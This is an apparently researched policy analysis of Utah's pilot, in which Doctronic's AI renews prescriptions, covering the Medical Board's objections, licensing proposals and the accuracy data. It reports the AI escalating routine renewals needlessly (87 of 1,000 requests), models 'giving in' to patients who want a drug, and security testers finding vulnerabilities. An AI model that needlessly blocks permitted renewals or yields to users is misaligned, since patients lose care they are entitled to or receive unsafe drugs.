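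The Board's second clinical point was that patients who keep renewing without an assessment may stay on "outdated or suboptimal therapy for months or years". The state's safeguards address this problem less well. The renewal does no direct harm, but the patient misses a better treatment. For example, someone whose old antidepressant works tolerably might do much better on another, but their answers to the chatbot would not signal a problem. Doctronic's AI is not allowed to change a treatment, and a tolerable result is not an obvious reason to send the patient to a physician. The limit on repeat renewals would eventually bring such a patient to a clinician.

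On procedure, the Board objected to the late notice and wanted medical professionals to review every such proposal before launch. Officials told KUER that state law did not require the department to consult the Board, and the Board had not claimed otherwise. Its members objected that officials had bypassed the state's own medical advisers on a medical question.

The agreement published by the Utah Department of Commerce (2026) includes a promise to share benchmark results with the state medical board. That would have let members judge the results after launch, but not the plan beforehand. The promise also makes it odder that nobody told them about the pilot.

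### What the state answered

Boyd and Mark Steinagel, director of the Utah Division of Professional Licensing, replied the next evening in a letter from the Division and the Office. They refused to suspend the pilot and answered the Board on several points.

Boyd and Steinagel began by pointing out that medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch. But they did not name the reviewers, list the suggestions they had rejected, or say whether the reviewers thought the pilot should go ahead. KUER asked the department about the reviewers' overall conclusions and did not get an immediate answer.

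On safety, they relied mainly on the physician review in Phase One, which meant the programme was "already operating safely at the standard of care". They also listed protections that would continue after Phase One, such as the AI's interview and automatic escalation.

In a separate statement to KUER, the department went further and dismissed the Board's concerns as "rooted in misperceptions" about how the pilot worked. The criticism is partly fair, because the Board did not mention in its letter that physicians were approving every order, and a reader would assume that the AI was already acting alone. But the state had encouraged that impression. In a January news release, it announced that Doctronic would become "the first AI to legally prescribe routine refills" through an "autonomous AI health platform". In April, officials told the Salt Lake City television station KUTV that there was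 no autonomous prescribing, while a department spokesperson told MedPage Today that in future phases "it is expected that the AI will work autonomously".

The Board was asking about those future phases as well. Boyd and Steinagel described them accurately in their reply, but refused to suspend the pilot because it was still in Phase One. That reason will no longer apply to the first group of drugs once it moves to Phase Two. The state would then need a different reason, such as evidence that the AI rarely makes a dangerous mistake when nobody checks its decisions first. The reply did not define the "consistent safety" that the AI must show before that move, or offer the Board a say in the decision to make it.

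Boyd and Steinagel also did not address liability, which members had raised in March, or apologize for the late notice. They invited the Board to look at how often the AI and physicians agreed, comment on future health proposals, and help find specialists to review those proposals. The first offer was a small concession, given what the contract already promised.

Boyd and Steinagel's last point, made in a footnote, was that letters of this kind "may only come out of public meetings" and that doing business outside them sidestepped the intent of Utah's Open and Public Meetings Act. The Act is meant to make public bodies deliberate in the open, and to discourage the kind of private agreement that 11 of the Board's 14 members had reached on a joint position. But the objection was to how the Board had acted and had no bearing on whether the pilot was safe. It also came from two offices that had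 kept their agreement with Doctronic quiet for more than ten weeks.

Outside the Board, people disagreed about what a suspension would achieve. An opinion piece in the Deseret News (2026) argued that a pilot exists to produce the data for weighing an unfamiliar technology's risks and rewards, so stopping it would leave them unknown. Aaron, who teaches at the University of Utah and is trained in both law and medicine, told KUER that the pilot's method of collecting data looked flawed to him. If so, the pilot could harm patients without producing the reliable data on which the opinion piece's argument depends. He wanted the state to suspend the programme and redesign it.

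### The Board ratifies its letter

The members dealt with the footnote at an open meeting on 21 May. Margaret Busse, who heads the Department of Commerce, attended in person with Steinagel and Boyd. An assistant attorney general reviewed the Open and Public Meetings Act with the Board, and Boyd described what his office had changed since the members complained. William Hamilton, a physician, then moved to ratify the letter and enter it into the record. The motion passed unanimously, according to the Utah Medical Board's minutes.

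Both public members attended that meeting and explained why they had not signed in April, but the minutes do not record their reasons. Hamilton said he appreciated the integration of AI but was concerned about how the state had gone about it. Nicole Clark, who teaches medical residents, said AI could help but needed balance. The members also voted unanimously for a joint meeting with the Office on how to regulate AI pilots safely.

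They held it on 18 June. Representatives of the Federation of State Medical Boards, the national body for the boards that license doctors, told the members that the federation had written guidance for AI that assists a clinician, but none for AI that acts by itself. McOmber wanted the state to settle what AI can currently do in medicine and extend it slowly from there. Mark Sendak, a physician who runs a health AI company and sits on the Office's advisory group, thought the sandbox could help strike a regulatory balance, and urged the state to have front-line clinicians work on the problems themselves.

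James Sutton, a physician assistant on the Board, complained that the discussion had started with "how do we do this" rather than "should we do this", according to the Utah Medical Board's minutes. By June, the Board itself was largely focused on how to do it. Much of that month's meeting was about whether to form a working group or a review panel, and staff took the names of members who wanted to work with the Office. The working group was on the Board's agendas for July and September.

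In slides for the Board, the State of Utah asked for help evaluating about 40 new pilot proposals. It also listed "disintermediation of trusted providers", meaning that patients bypass the doctors they know, among the risks people had raised with it. The Board did not get the suspension it had requested, but it gained a role in reviewing later pilots, and the Office tightened some of this pilot's terms.

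### National groups take up the Board's case

Public Citizen (2026) wrote to Boyd on 13 May to support the suspension. It argued that his office understands technology but is not a medical licensing authority, and should defer to the Board on patient safety. It also asked for records of when clinicians overrule the AI, because a physician's name on a system doesn't prove that the physician supervises it. In a joint letter on 30 July (Public Citizen, 2026), 11 organisations asked the Federation to press medical boards in every state to oppose AI renewals until regulators have reviewed their legality and safety.

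The American Medical Association (AMA) adopted new policies at its annual meeting in June. According to *AMA policies to ensure AI supports—not replaces—physician judgment*, AI should be "an assistive tool—not an autonomous decision-maker". The AMA's older policies call for a physician to step in earlier as the possible harm to a patient grows, which might allow later review of an allergy tablet than of a blood thinner. But they also oppose letting AI produce records or other content on a physician's behalf without that physician's consent and "final review". That requirement would be hard to reconcile with the contract, which after Phase One allows an order to carry the name of a doctor who never read the case.

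### Whose financial interest?

The Board gave no evidence for its charge that financial motives had swayed the state, and officials denied it. Supporters of medical AI instead accused its opponents of having financial motives. Adam Meier, health policy director at the Cicero Institute, told the Associated Press that whoever goes first will "take the slings and arrows" because of economic interests and worries about jobs. Cicero, a think tank that favours AI, wrote the template for many of the state bills that would license AI medical services. Its founder, Joe Lonsdale, also co-founded the software company Palantir.

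Doctors have money at stake, but little of it is in renewals, which are mostly unpaid work when patients request them by message. A practice that requires a visit before renewing would lose the visit fee if its patients used Doctronic instead. Doctronic's founders have wider ambitions, and an expansion beyond renewals would be a larger financial threat to doctors.

Some of the evidence fits Meier's charge. All but one of the Board's clinicians signed the April letter, and neither public member did. In March, a physician named Roxanne Tyroch submitted a resolution, *Artificial Intelligence Scope of Practice* (2026), to the AMA's section for doctors in private practice. Tyroch cited Doctronic's pilot and Cicero's template, and asked the AMA to draft model legislation declaring that AI "will not be used as a prescriptive or care management substitute for a physician". The proposed ban has no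 exception for a system that proves safe. A group worried only about safety would have little reason to permanently ban safe software, although someone might also support the ban because software can't be held accountable for its mistakes as a licensed doctor can.

Other evidence points the other way. The American College of Physicians opposes autonomous renewals "unless and until" independent evidence shows they are safe and effective, a condition Doctronic could meet. Public Citizen earns no fees from patients. The Board's public members were reluctant in April, but the Board ratified the letter unanimously a month later. The profession isn't united either. Bruce (2026), in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*, lists two of the state's big health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, as having signed on to Utah's programme by October.

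Smith answered the charge with a medical argument, using his example of blood thinners. "Just because something was prescribed before does not mean it's appropriate now," he told the Associated Press. He didn't need to discuss doctors' incomes, because the danger to a patient doesn't depend on what the doctor who points it out stands to gain.

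## The view that AI may prescribe once it has qualified

Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, accepts AI prescribing in principle, unlike the Medical Board. His main objection to Utah's pilot is that officials should have demanded data on renewals before the service opened. He told the Associated Press, in a story carried by ABC News, that "mostly they're accepting the company's word on good faith".

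Little such data existed when he spoke. The only publication about Doctronic's technology was the company's own study of 500 cases, which compared the AI's diagnoses with doctors'. Software that can diagnose an illness from the record of a consultation may still fail to ask a patient on apixaban whether they have started taking ibuprofen. Mello also found the pre-launch evidence limited, and pointed out in March that the state had no plan for an independent evaluation. The Office has since started one.

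Katherine Goodman and Daniel Morgan of the University of Maryland took a similar position in *Medical AI safety research must be ramped up now* (2026). They saw reasons to be "cautiously enthusiastic", partly because patients could get their medicines more easily. But they warned that AI is bad at recognising when it needs help, which matters once doctors stop checking every decision and see only the cases that the AI passes to them. Zach Boyd, the Office's director, told the Associated Press that Doctronic's system has so far often sent doctors uncontroversial cases. That is somewhat reassuring, though a system can refer too many easy cases and still fail to refer hard ones.

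Ravi Parikh, Sara Gerke and Glenn Cohen wrote in the New England Journal of Medicine that AI renewals might help in carefully defined settings, according to Winship Cancer Institute's *Researchers explore legal and ethical questions raised by Utah AI prescription pilot*. They were more worried about drugs whose dose often needs adjusting and patients whose condition can change quickly.

### A licence for software

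Bressman set out his alternative seven weeks before Utah announced the pilot. *Software as a Medical Practitioner* (2025), which he wrote with Carmel Shachar, Ariel Stern and Ateev Mehrotra, proposed licensing clinical AI much as states license clinicians. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews medical software as a device and has cleared more than 1,000 AI tools this way, mostly for narrow tasks such as reading one kind of scan.

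Dattani (2025) explains in *From Software to Practitioner*, a summary of the article, that this kind of review suits generative AI poorly. Developers keep changing their models after the review, and nobody can list in advance everything a general-purpose model might do. If one company built the model and another adapted it, regulators may not know which to hold responsible.

Under the proposed licence, an AI system would first pass tests of the specific skills it needs. It would then work under supervision at an accredited health system, in the equivalent of a doctor's residency. The licence would list what the AI may do, for which patients and with how much independence, according to a summary by the University of Pennsylvania's health economics institute, Penn LDI. Regulators would retest the system every year with updated tests. If something went wrong, they could demand a fix, put the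 system on probation or revoke its licence, and they would publish the action they took.

In April 2026, Alon Bergman, Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel published a similar plan in JAMA. Bergman told Penn LDI that the AI would have to score at or above the median of recent human test-takers on all three parts of the US medical licensing exam. This is stricter than the rule for doctors, many of whom pass with scores below the median, but it may not exclude many AI systems. Bressman wrote that month in *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah* (2026) that passing such an exam is "no longer a meaningful benchmark", because a model can do well on it and still invent facts, give in to the user or behave unpredictably with real patients. Giving in is an obvious danger in renewals, where patients usually come because they want the drug.

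Bergman's plan would therefore also depend mostly on the supervised period. In his example, a rural clinic has lost its physicians. Even after qualifying, the AI there might be licensed to take histories and recommend next steps, but not to prescribe without a clinician. Utah's agreement already allows more than that from Phase Two.

The journal that published Bressman's proposal also ran an editorial on it. Rittenberg, Perlis and Inouye (2025), in *Applying Clinical Licensure Principles to Artificial Intelligence*, called the proposal a "clever thought experiment" and liked its flexibility. But they thought a central regulator would probably still have to check each model for its particular dangers before anyone used it, and they weren't sure that medical boards could develop the expertise to license AI. Utah's Medical Board had reason to share that doubt, since the slides from its June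 meeting, the State of Utah's *AI in Clinical Medicine*, list "no framework for competency, scope, or oversight" among the gaps in regulation.

Licensing also appeals to people who want AI to spread faster. AI health companies are lobbying for a single national licence because state-by-state approval slows them down, according to Global Relay's *AI firms push national licensing system amid clinical liability questions*. The Cicero Institute's *AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), a template for state bills, would create a licensing board that needs a two-thirds vote to restrict what AI may do. Bressman and Cicero both want licences but disagree about how hard they should be to get.

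### The comparison with early American medicine

Bressman compares Utah's approach with American medicine before doctors had common standards. States began licensing doctors widely in the late nineteenth century, in response to untrained practitioners and dubious remedies. But when Abraham Flexner surveyed medical schools in the United States and Canada for a 1910 report, he found huge differences in what they taught. The reforms that followed made training much more uniform. States still license doctors, but they now rely on largely the same national requirements.

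The comparison fits Utah best on common standards. The later acne pilot requires a minimum rate of agreement with physicians, but Doctronic's contract does not, so two AI systems in the same state can qualify for lighter supervision under different rules, and another state could choose a third set. According to the Utah Medical Board, Tina Hernandez-Boussard of Stanford University reminded members at the board's June meeting that the problem was bigger than one state.

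Bressman also wrote that companies "define their own benchmarks" and then persuade regulators to accept them. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy denies that companies set their own benchmarks. It writes in its published answers that an applicant may propose them, but the Office and the licensing agency must approve them with advice from clinicians. This approval is an important check, though the process is fairly close to what Bressman described. The Office also says that a tool ordinarily has to meet a numeric agreement rate before it moves to lighter monitoring, which would make Doctronic's contract an exception.

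Supporters of the pilot could point out that higher standards protected patients from bad doctors but also left some communities with fewer doctors. Many medical schools closed in the years around Flexner's report, including five of the seven that trained Black doctors. Utah's officials fear a similar trade-off if patients have to wait for a national AI standard.

The comparison with doctors is weaker in other respects, because a careless doctor harms only their own patients, while every copy of an AI system has the same flaws. If Doctronic's system failed to recognise a dangerous combination of drugs, it would fail for every patient taking them. Engineers could also protect all of those patients by correcting the fault once.

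Software can also change overnight, while doctors usually change over years. *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026) describes medical AI that keeps learning while in use, so that the system treating patients is no longer the one a regulator approved. Doctronic hasn't described its system as learning by itself, but the company can adjust it between one patient and the next.

A regulator could test software far more thoroughly than a licensing board can test a doctor. After every update, it could run thousands of invented patients through the system, and it could change one fact at a time, for example by adding a pregnancy to an otherwise ordinary lisinopril request. No board could examine a doctor this way. If anything, holding AI only to the standard set for doctors would be too lenient.

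Simulated consultations could come before a residency with real patients, but they couldn't yet replace one. *ResidencyRL* (2026) trained an AI through such consultations, and clinicians who didn't know which version they were judging preferred it to the untrained one, especially for how thoroughly it took a history. The researchers still called the gap between simulation and clinical practice "substantial".

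### Four models for after the sandbox

At the June meeting, Boyd presented his office's ideas for long-term regulation of medical AI to the Medical Board. The State of Utah's slides describe each of the four regulatory models in only a few words, so most of the detail has to come from existing law and from research on similar schemes.

In the first, collaborative practice, the AI would work under a physician. Utah law already allows associate physicians, who are medical graduates without a completed residency, to practise under an agreement with a fully licensed doctor. *The oversight of autonomous artificial intelligence* (2022) draws on the rules for nurse practitioners and includes the option of a "supervisory protocol" with direct oversight by a physician. The developer would mainly have to convince the supervising physician that the AI was competent, and the state would hold that physician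 accountable. After a software update, the physician would have to decide whether the AI was still safe to rely on, which few doctors are equipped to test.

Doctronic's later phases slightly resemble this model, but they involve little collaboration because the agreement protects a named prescriber only if they take no part in the case.

The second model, physician licensure, is close to Bressman's proposal. The FDA would first evaluate the AI's training, the state would monitor a "digital residency" with real patients, and the Division would then enforce the rules, as it does for doctors. Utah couldn't operate this model alone, because the FDA has not authorised any AI chatbot. The slides also don't cover what would happen after an update. Bressman and colleagues propose retesting every year, and Bergman proposes renewing the licence every one or two years, but a company might release many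 versions in that time. Retesting after each significant update would make more sense.

The Office could fairly argue that Phase One is already a digital residency, since a physician checks every decision. The main difference is that an accredited health system would do the checking in Bressman's version, whereas Doctronic's reviewers work for the company whose product they are judging.

In a clinical-trial framework, the AI's developer would have to show independent researchers and regulators that patients do at least as well with the AI as with ordinary prescribing. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* (2026) sets out six stages for AI that helps choose heart-rhythm drugs. The first two are tests on old records and on patients from other places and periods. The AI then runs on current patients without affecting their care. Next, researchers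 study how clinicians use it, then compare it with conventional prescribing in a randomised trial. The last stage is monitoring in everyday use. Choosing a drug is harder than renewing one, so renewals might need fewer stages.

Developers would have to lock the model before the prospective tests begin, and the trial's plan would have to cover any updates. This makes it clearest which version the evidence applies to. But it is slow, and a company might have replaced the model by the time the results arrived.

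The last model, lifecycle management, focuses on what happens after launch. The state would watch for harm to patients, bias, and "drift" (changes in performance as patients or medical practice change). The developer would have to keep showing the regulator that the system still worked, and any update would be another reason to check. This suits software better than a yearly exam does, but *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (2026), a review of studies on AI in clinical use, found little direct evidence of how organisations monitor, adapt and retire their models. Monitoring also doesn't settle Bressman's main question, which is how good an AI must be before it is first used on patients.

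Utah could combine these approaches. For example, it could require a trial before granting a licence and lifecycle monitoring afterwards.

### Whether the evidence can come before the patients

Supporters of the pilot reply that the evidence Bressman wants can come only from supervised use. The Office writes in *Policy Work* that "we cannot regulate what we do not yet understand". Hodan Omaar of the think tank Center for Data Innovation argued in *Utah Shows How States Should Regulate AI in Healthcare* (2026) that "avoiding AI is not the same as making it safe", and recommended Utah's sandbox to other states. In their April letter, the heads of the Utah Division of Professional Licensing and the Office called each agreement a "controlled test". The test is controlled in the sense that officials supervise it, but it has no control group.

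The supporters are right about some of the evidence, since nobody can learn from old records how patients will answer a chatbot or whether having one will lead them to skip appointments. But the Office could have learned a good deal about the AI's decisions without letting it renew any prescriptions.

Researchers call this a silent trial. The AI assesses real patients as they come in, their doctors treat them without seeing its conclusions, and the researchers compare the two afterwards. *The silent trial* (2022) reports on a model built to identify infants whose swollen kidneys were caused by a blockage. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance, the model had scored 0.90 in development. It scored 0.50 with new patients, but no child's treatment depended on it. The new patients differed in age and in the mix of left and right kidneys, and the image format had changed.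 Once the researchers had corrected for these differences, the model scored between 0.85 and 0.91 on two further sets of patients.

A trial of renewals couldn't be completely silent, because Doctronic's AI has to interview the patient. A clinic could have asked volunteers to answer the chatbot's questions, then had their own doctor decide on the renewal without seeing the AI's recommendation. This probably wouldn't have needed a waiver of prescribing law, since a doctor would have issued every order. It would have taken up patients' time, and some might have answered carelessly because their answers wouldn't affect the renewal. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* notes that silent trials have no standard method yet. Utah would therefore still have had to decide what counted as a pass.

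A silent trial also could not show whether the service helps people stay on their medicines, because that requires a trial in which some patients use it. *AI as an intervention* (2025) recommends silent trials partly because randomised trials are expensive, and a silent trial can show whether a model is good enough to justify one.

Phase One already provided part of what Bressman asked for. His April essay describes Doctronic's software as prescribing "autonomously", but a physician was still approving every order at the time, so patients faced much less risk than the word implies. His objection applies more strongly to Phase Two.

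The Office has since moved closer to his position by adding outside checks on new proposals. It could also improve the evidence from Doctronic while Phase One lasts by having the reviewing physicians record their own decisions before they see the AI's.

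## Is the system accurate enough? What the data show

Public evidence on the accuracy of Doctronic's AI comes from a company study of urgent-care visits and from the first five months of the pilot. Only the study was available when Utah announced the pilot. Deseret News (2026) reported that day, citing Doctronic, that the system matched physicians' treatment plans 99% of the time. Readers could easily mistake this for a figure about renewals, which the study did not test. In the pilot, physicians questioned about one in eleven of the renewals the AI recommended.

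### The study of 500 urgent-care visits

*Toward the Autonomous AI Doctor* (Hayat, Kudrautsau and colleagues, 2025) compared Doctronic's AI with human clinicians on 500 consecutive telehealth visits from the first week of March 2025. The patients' median age was 39, and the most common conditions were sinusitis, influenza and bronchitis. Each patient first answered the AI's questions in a text chat that typically lasted about eight minutes. The AI then wrote a medical note with at least four possible diagnoses and a plan for tests and treatment. A clinician received this note, saw the patient by video and wrote a separate note. An OpenAI model then compared the two notes.

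The AI's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of visits, and at least one of its top four diagnoses did in 95.4%. The OpenAI model rated the treatment plans as compatible in 496 of the 500 visits (99.2%). It found no invented diagnoses or treatments, though a sample of that size can only rule out a rate above 0.7%.

The plans matched more often than the diagnoses, which is often reasonable because doctors treat many viral infections the same way. But the AI also wrote long plans that covered several possibilities, which made a match more likely. In an example from the paper's appendix, a woman had a sore throat, an upset stomach and a headache. The AI's leading diagnosis was a viral infection, and its plan included an antibiotic if a test confirmed strep throat. The clinician learned that the woman's daughter had just come down with strep, and treated the woman for it. The OpenAI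 model counted the two plans as matching, although the AI's note contained nothing about the daughter. Across all 500 visits, the OpenAI model rated the overall similarity of the notes at only 6.1 out of 10 on average.

The clinicians had the AI's note before they saw the patient, and Hayat and colleagues acknowledge that this may have biased the clinicians towards the AI's conclusions. In all four pairs of notes in the appendix, the clinician refers to the intake instead of writing out the whole history.

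A physician then examined 97 visits in which the OpenAI model had classified the AI's and the clinician's leading diagnoses as different. (An 81% match leaves only 95, and the researchers do not explain the other two.) In 36 visits, the diagnoses were the same but worded differently. The physician preferred the AI's note in 35 visits (36.1%) and the clinician's in nine, so the AI's was chosen about four-fifths of the time when the physician had a preference. The physician could not decide in the other 17.

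At least some of that result looks justified. One woman had sharp pain in her side a week after finishing antibiotics for a urinary infection. The AI recommended tests for a kidney stone or kidney infection, while the clinician told her to take ibuprofen and watch for other symptoms. But the physician could tell from the style which notes the AI had written, and didn't know what happened to the patients afterwards. All the researchers own a stake in Doctronic. They also didn't review the visits where the diagnoses matched in this way, so they would have missed any error the AI and the clinician shared.

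Hayat and colleagues acknowledge this last problem, writing that "the findings show agreement, not accuracy". But Doctronic's page publicising the study, *AI Doctor Achieves 99% Treatment Plan Consistency with Clinicians*, describes an AI that treats patients "with accuracy matching that of experienced human physicians". The same page credits the work to Doctronic and researchers from the University of California San Francisco, but the only author with a post at the university is Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's co-founder.

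Even a flawless study of urgent care would provide little evidence about renewals. Urgent care patients come with a complaint and want to describe it, whereas someone renewing a blood-pressure prescription may feel fine and just want the tablets. The AI therefore has to find problems the patient has no reason to mention, such as an overdue blood test. About half of the patients in the study had at least two chronic conditions, but the researchers didn't examine whether those patients should stay on their regular medicines.

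In one appendix example similar to the task in Utah, a 66-year-old woman with a sore throat was taking levothyroxine and hydrochlorothiazide, both on Utah's list. The AI recorded no recent changes in her medicines, but the clinician learned that she had taken metronidazole, an antibiotic, the week before. The AI and the clinician both diagnosed thrush and recommended the same drug for it, so the OpenAI model scored the visit as a match. The omission did no harm in this case, but finding out about other medicines is central to a renewal interview. One example chosen by the researchers isn't enough to estimate how often this happens.

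The study is also old by AI standards. Doctronic has presumably changed its underlying models since March 2025, and the current system may be considerably better.

### The pilot's first five months

The state published the pilot's first results in May 2026. They are more relevant than the study because they come from actual renewal requests. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28% to a physician. Reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and 69% of the escalations. For every 1,000 requests, that works out as follows:

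| What the AI did | What the first physician thought | Requests per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended renewal | Agreed | 655 |
| Recommended renewal | Wanted more information | 65 |
| Escalated | Agreed | 193 |
| Escalated | Found the AI overly cautious | 87 |

The AI and the first physician therefore agreed on about 85% of all requests. Press reports usually quote the 91% figure, which covers only the renewals that the AI recommended.

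Most renewal requests are appropriate, so even a crude system would often agree with a doctor. Assuming physicians would have renewed the 87 prescriptions they thought the AI had escalated needlessly, a system that approved everything would have matched them on 742 of 1,000 requests. Doctronic's AI matched them on 848. Cohen's kappa, a statistic that corrects for chance agreement, is about 0.6 here, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. So the AI distinguishes between requests, but much less well than "91%" suggests.

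According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, when physicians did not accept a recommended renewal, they wanted more information, such as laboratory results to confirm that the drug was still suitable. This is a milder objection than rejecting the drug, and many of those patients may have later received the same prescription. After Phase One, however, a request for more information would come too late to delay the order.

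### The second physician and the 97% figure

The state also reports a higher agreement rate of 97%. Fierce Healthcare explains that this figure also counts the second physician's opinion. It is the share of recommended renewals that at least one of the two physicians found appropriate, based on the information the AI had gathered.

This way of counting favors the system, because a second opinion can only raise the score. Nobody seems to have rechecked the 91% that the first physician approved, and another doctor might have questioned some of those.

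In the remaining 3% of approvals, neither physician was satisfied. If the 1,000 patients in Phase Two each make one request and the AI performs as it has so far, it would approve 720 requests. About 22 of those would go to a pharmacy even though two doctors would have wanted more information first.

In its slides for the Medical Board, the State of Utah makes a stronger claim, that reviewers agree with the AI "as often as they agree with each other". This would be good news if true, since nobody can expect an AI to agree with doctors more than doctors agree among themselves, but the published figures aren't enough to check it. The second physician disagreed with the first in about two-thirds of the cases they both saw, but those cases had already caused doubt. For a fair comparison, two physicians would have to judge the same random sample separately, without seeing the AI's answer.

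The severity of disagreements matters more than their number, because the AI could agree with doctors as often as they agree with each other and still make very different mistakes. Two doctors might disagree mainly about whether a patient on a statin needs a blood test this month or next, while the AI's disagreements with them included a few cases where the patient was bleeding.

### How serious the disagreements were

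According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, the risk scores that Doctronic reported for disagreements in roughly the first three months ranged from "no risk" to "minor-to-moderate risk". The later slides describe the risk as "generally mild", which is slightly weaker because it allows for exceptions. This is still the most reassuring result from the pilot. If the AI were often approving drugs that could put someone in hospital, some of those cases should have appeared among the disagreements.

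However, the ratings cover only errors that a physician noticed, and they started with the company's own analysis. The absence of any reported serious incident is even weaker evidence. Because physicians had to approve every order, the safety record would look the same if the AI had made several dangerous mistakes and the physicians had caught them all.

State officials also describe the system as overcautious and are content with that. According to TechTarget, the Office wrote that reducing overcaution would eventually improve access to care, "but we aren't rushing to see that happen". Whether the AI is overcautious depends on which physician's judgement is used. By the first physician's, it was too cautious in 87 of 1,000 requests and not cautious enough in 65, a fairly even split. If the second physician's approval is treated as final, the 65 fall to about 22, and the AI was too cautious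 about four times as often as it was not cautious enough. A system that is too cautious with most patients can also still approve a few requests it should have stopped.

Outside security testers found vulnerabilities, but the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy concluded that the pilot's guardrails substantially limit the likelihood of harm to typical users.

### What Utah has not published

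The biggest gap in the data is the number of cases. Fierce Healthcare describes the sample as small but gives no count. If there were 250 requests, the AI would have recommended about 180 renewals, and the true agreement rate could plausibly be from 86% to 94%. With only 50 recommended renewals, the range would be 80% to 96%. The 3% figure is even less certain, because with 180 renewals it would represent five or six people.

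Without counts for each drug, readers also can't tell how many requests involved the medicines that worry the Medical Board. If most were for allergy tablets and statins, 91 percent agreement would be a poor guide to how well the system handles blood thinners.

All of these decisions came from Doctronic's own physicians. In its slides, the State of Utah lists an independent evaluation, which it had already started, and third-party validation of the reported data. Validating the data can confirm that Doctronic counted correctly, but an evaluator also has to ask whether the physicians' decisions were right. The state has not named the evaluator on its pilot page or in the slides, and no findings seem to be public.

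Newer results may fill the gap. In July, The Philadelphia Inquirer carried an Associated Press report that Doctronic planned to publish peer-reviewed studies later in the year. On 12 October, *Utah Sandbox Approves AI Prescription Refills* (Yesil, 2026) still cited the 91% and 97% figures from May.

### What agreement with a doctor can show

A disagreement between the AI and a physician is useful because it identifies a case to examine. Agreement is harder to interpret, since both may be wrong for the same reason.

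The pilot's physicians judge each renewal from the information that the AI collected. Suppose that in ten of every 1,000 requests, the patient forgets to mention a medicine that makes the renewal dangerous, and it isn't in any pharmacy record. The AI approves all ten requests, and so does the physician, who reads the same answers and sees nothing wrong. The AI and the physician therefore agree in all ten cases even though the patients are at risk.

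Physician review catches errors much better when the AI has the right facts but draws the wrong conclusion. If a patient on apixaban reports black stools and the AI approves the renewal anyway, any attentive physician will stop it. Utah could measure how much automation bias weakens that attention by adding invented cases with known errors to the physicians' queue and counting how many they catch. High concordance would be much stronger evidence that the AI is accurate if physicians caught 95% of those errors than if they caught half.

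The American College of Physicians told the Medical Board in June that concordance rates do not, "standing alone", establish that the tool is safe to use independently. It wants an evaluation to cover whether the AI misses clinically significant problems, contributes to medication errors, or serves some groups of patients worse than others. Answering those questions requires information from outside the chat. For example, a pharmacist could phone a random sample of patients, list everything they take, and compare that with what they told the chatbot. This would be cheap and would give Utah its first estimate of how often patients leave something out.

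Supporters could fairly object that ordinary renewals also go wrong. A busy practice may approve a request after a glance at the chart, and a doctor can forget to order a blood test. If the AI made fewer harmful mistakes, patients would be better off with it. But concordance can't settle this, because it compares the AI with a Doctronic doctor who reads the AI's interview, not with the care these patients would otherwise get. Neither the state nor Doctronic has published an estimate of how often ordinary renewals harm patients.

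### Rare errors and the number of cases

Even perfect reviewers need many cases to detect a rare error. If a system makes a serious mistake in a proportion *p* of renewals, the chance that it makes none in *n* renewals is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this chance at 5% and solving for *p* gives roughly 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. This rule gives the upper limits of 1.2% after 250 cases without a serious error and 0.24% after 1,250.

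A system that makes serious errors at a rate of one in 200 renewals would still have a 29% chance of making none in 250 cases. To rule out a rate above one in 1,000 with 95% confidence, physicians would need to review about 3,000 cases without finding a serious error.

The limits are also too low if physicians miss some errors. If they catch only half, both limits double, to 2.4% and 0.48%. Repeat customers weaken the evidence further, because three renewals for the same person test the AI on only one medical history.

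The Office's newer rule counts each medication group separately. If there are nine groups, a clean record in all of them would lower the overall limit to about 0.13%. But the limit for blood thinners alone would still be 1.2%, and a rate that high would be alarming for drugs that can cause fatal bleeding.

In Phase Three, physicians will read only 5% to 10% of renewals. Suppose 30,000 patients each renew one drug every 90 days, which makes 10,000 renewals a month, and one in 1,000 renewals is harmful. The table shows the chance that the sample physicians read contains no harmful renewals.

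| Time in Phase Three | Harmful renewals, on average | Chance that a 5% sample misses all of them | Chance that a 10% sample misses all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 10 | 61% | 37% |
| 3 months | 30 | 22% | 5% |
| 6 months | 60 | 5% | 0.2% |

With a 5% sample, about 60 harmful renewals would have to go out before the state could be 95% sure that a physician had seen even one. This number doesn't depend on how many renewals the service handles. If the service issued 1,000 renewals a month and one of them was harmful, reaching 60 would take five years, longer than any sandbox agreement can last. A 10% sample halves the number to about 30.

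Pharmacists, patients and Doctronic's monitoring software might detect a harmful renewal sooner than physicians would. Random samples are also good at finding common problems. If an update caused the AI to make a mistake in 5% of renewals, a sample of 500 from the first month would contain about 25 mistakes.

To catch rare and dangerous errors, Utah would do better to choose some of the cases for physician review by risk. Suppose half of the ten harmful renewals in a month were among the riskiest 5% of orders, such as those for blood thinners and long-term steroids. If physicians read all 500 of those orders, they would see five harmful renewals. A random sample of 500 would contain only one every other month, on average. The state would still need some random reviews to catch mistakes with drugs that nobody expected to cause trouble.

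## Is a pharmacy record enough to renew a drug safely?

In the pilot's first five months, Doctronic's physicians wanted more information before accepting 9% of the renewals the AI recommended. Critics think the system should have had more information from the start. The AI uses a patient's Surescripts pharmacy history and what the patient tells the chatbot. A doctor renewing the same drug may also have the patient's electronic health record (EHR), where a clinic or hospital keeps test results, diagnoses and visit notes.

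In its memorandum of 6 May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) considered requiring Doctronic to obtain patients' electronic health records (EHRs). It described an EHR as "a clinical narrative" and a Surescripts history as "a fill record". It also accepted that a decision informed by an EHR is, in principle, easier to defend when renewal depends on recent changes in test or examination results.

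### What an EHR can add

| What a prescriber may need to know | What Doctronic's system has | What an EHR may add |
|---|---|---|
| Current medicines | Surescripts record and the patient's own list | A note that a doctor stopped or replaced a drug |
| Kidney, liver and thyroid function | The patient's answer on whether they had the tests | The results, and how they have changed |
| Blood pressure and heart rate | The patient's account | Readings from several visits |
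| New diagnoses | The patient's account | Conditions the patient may not mention |
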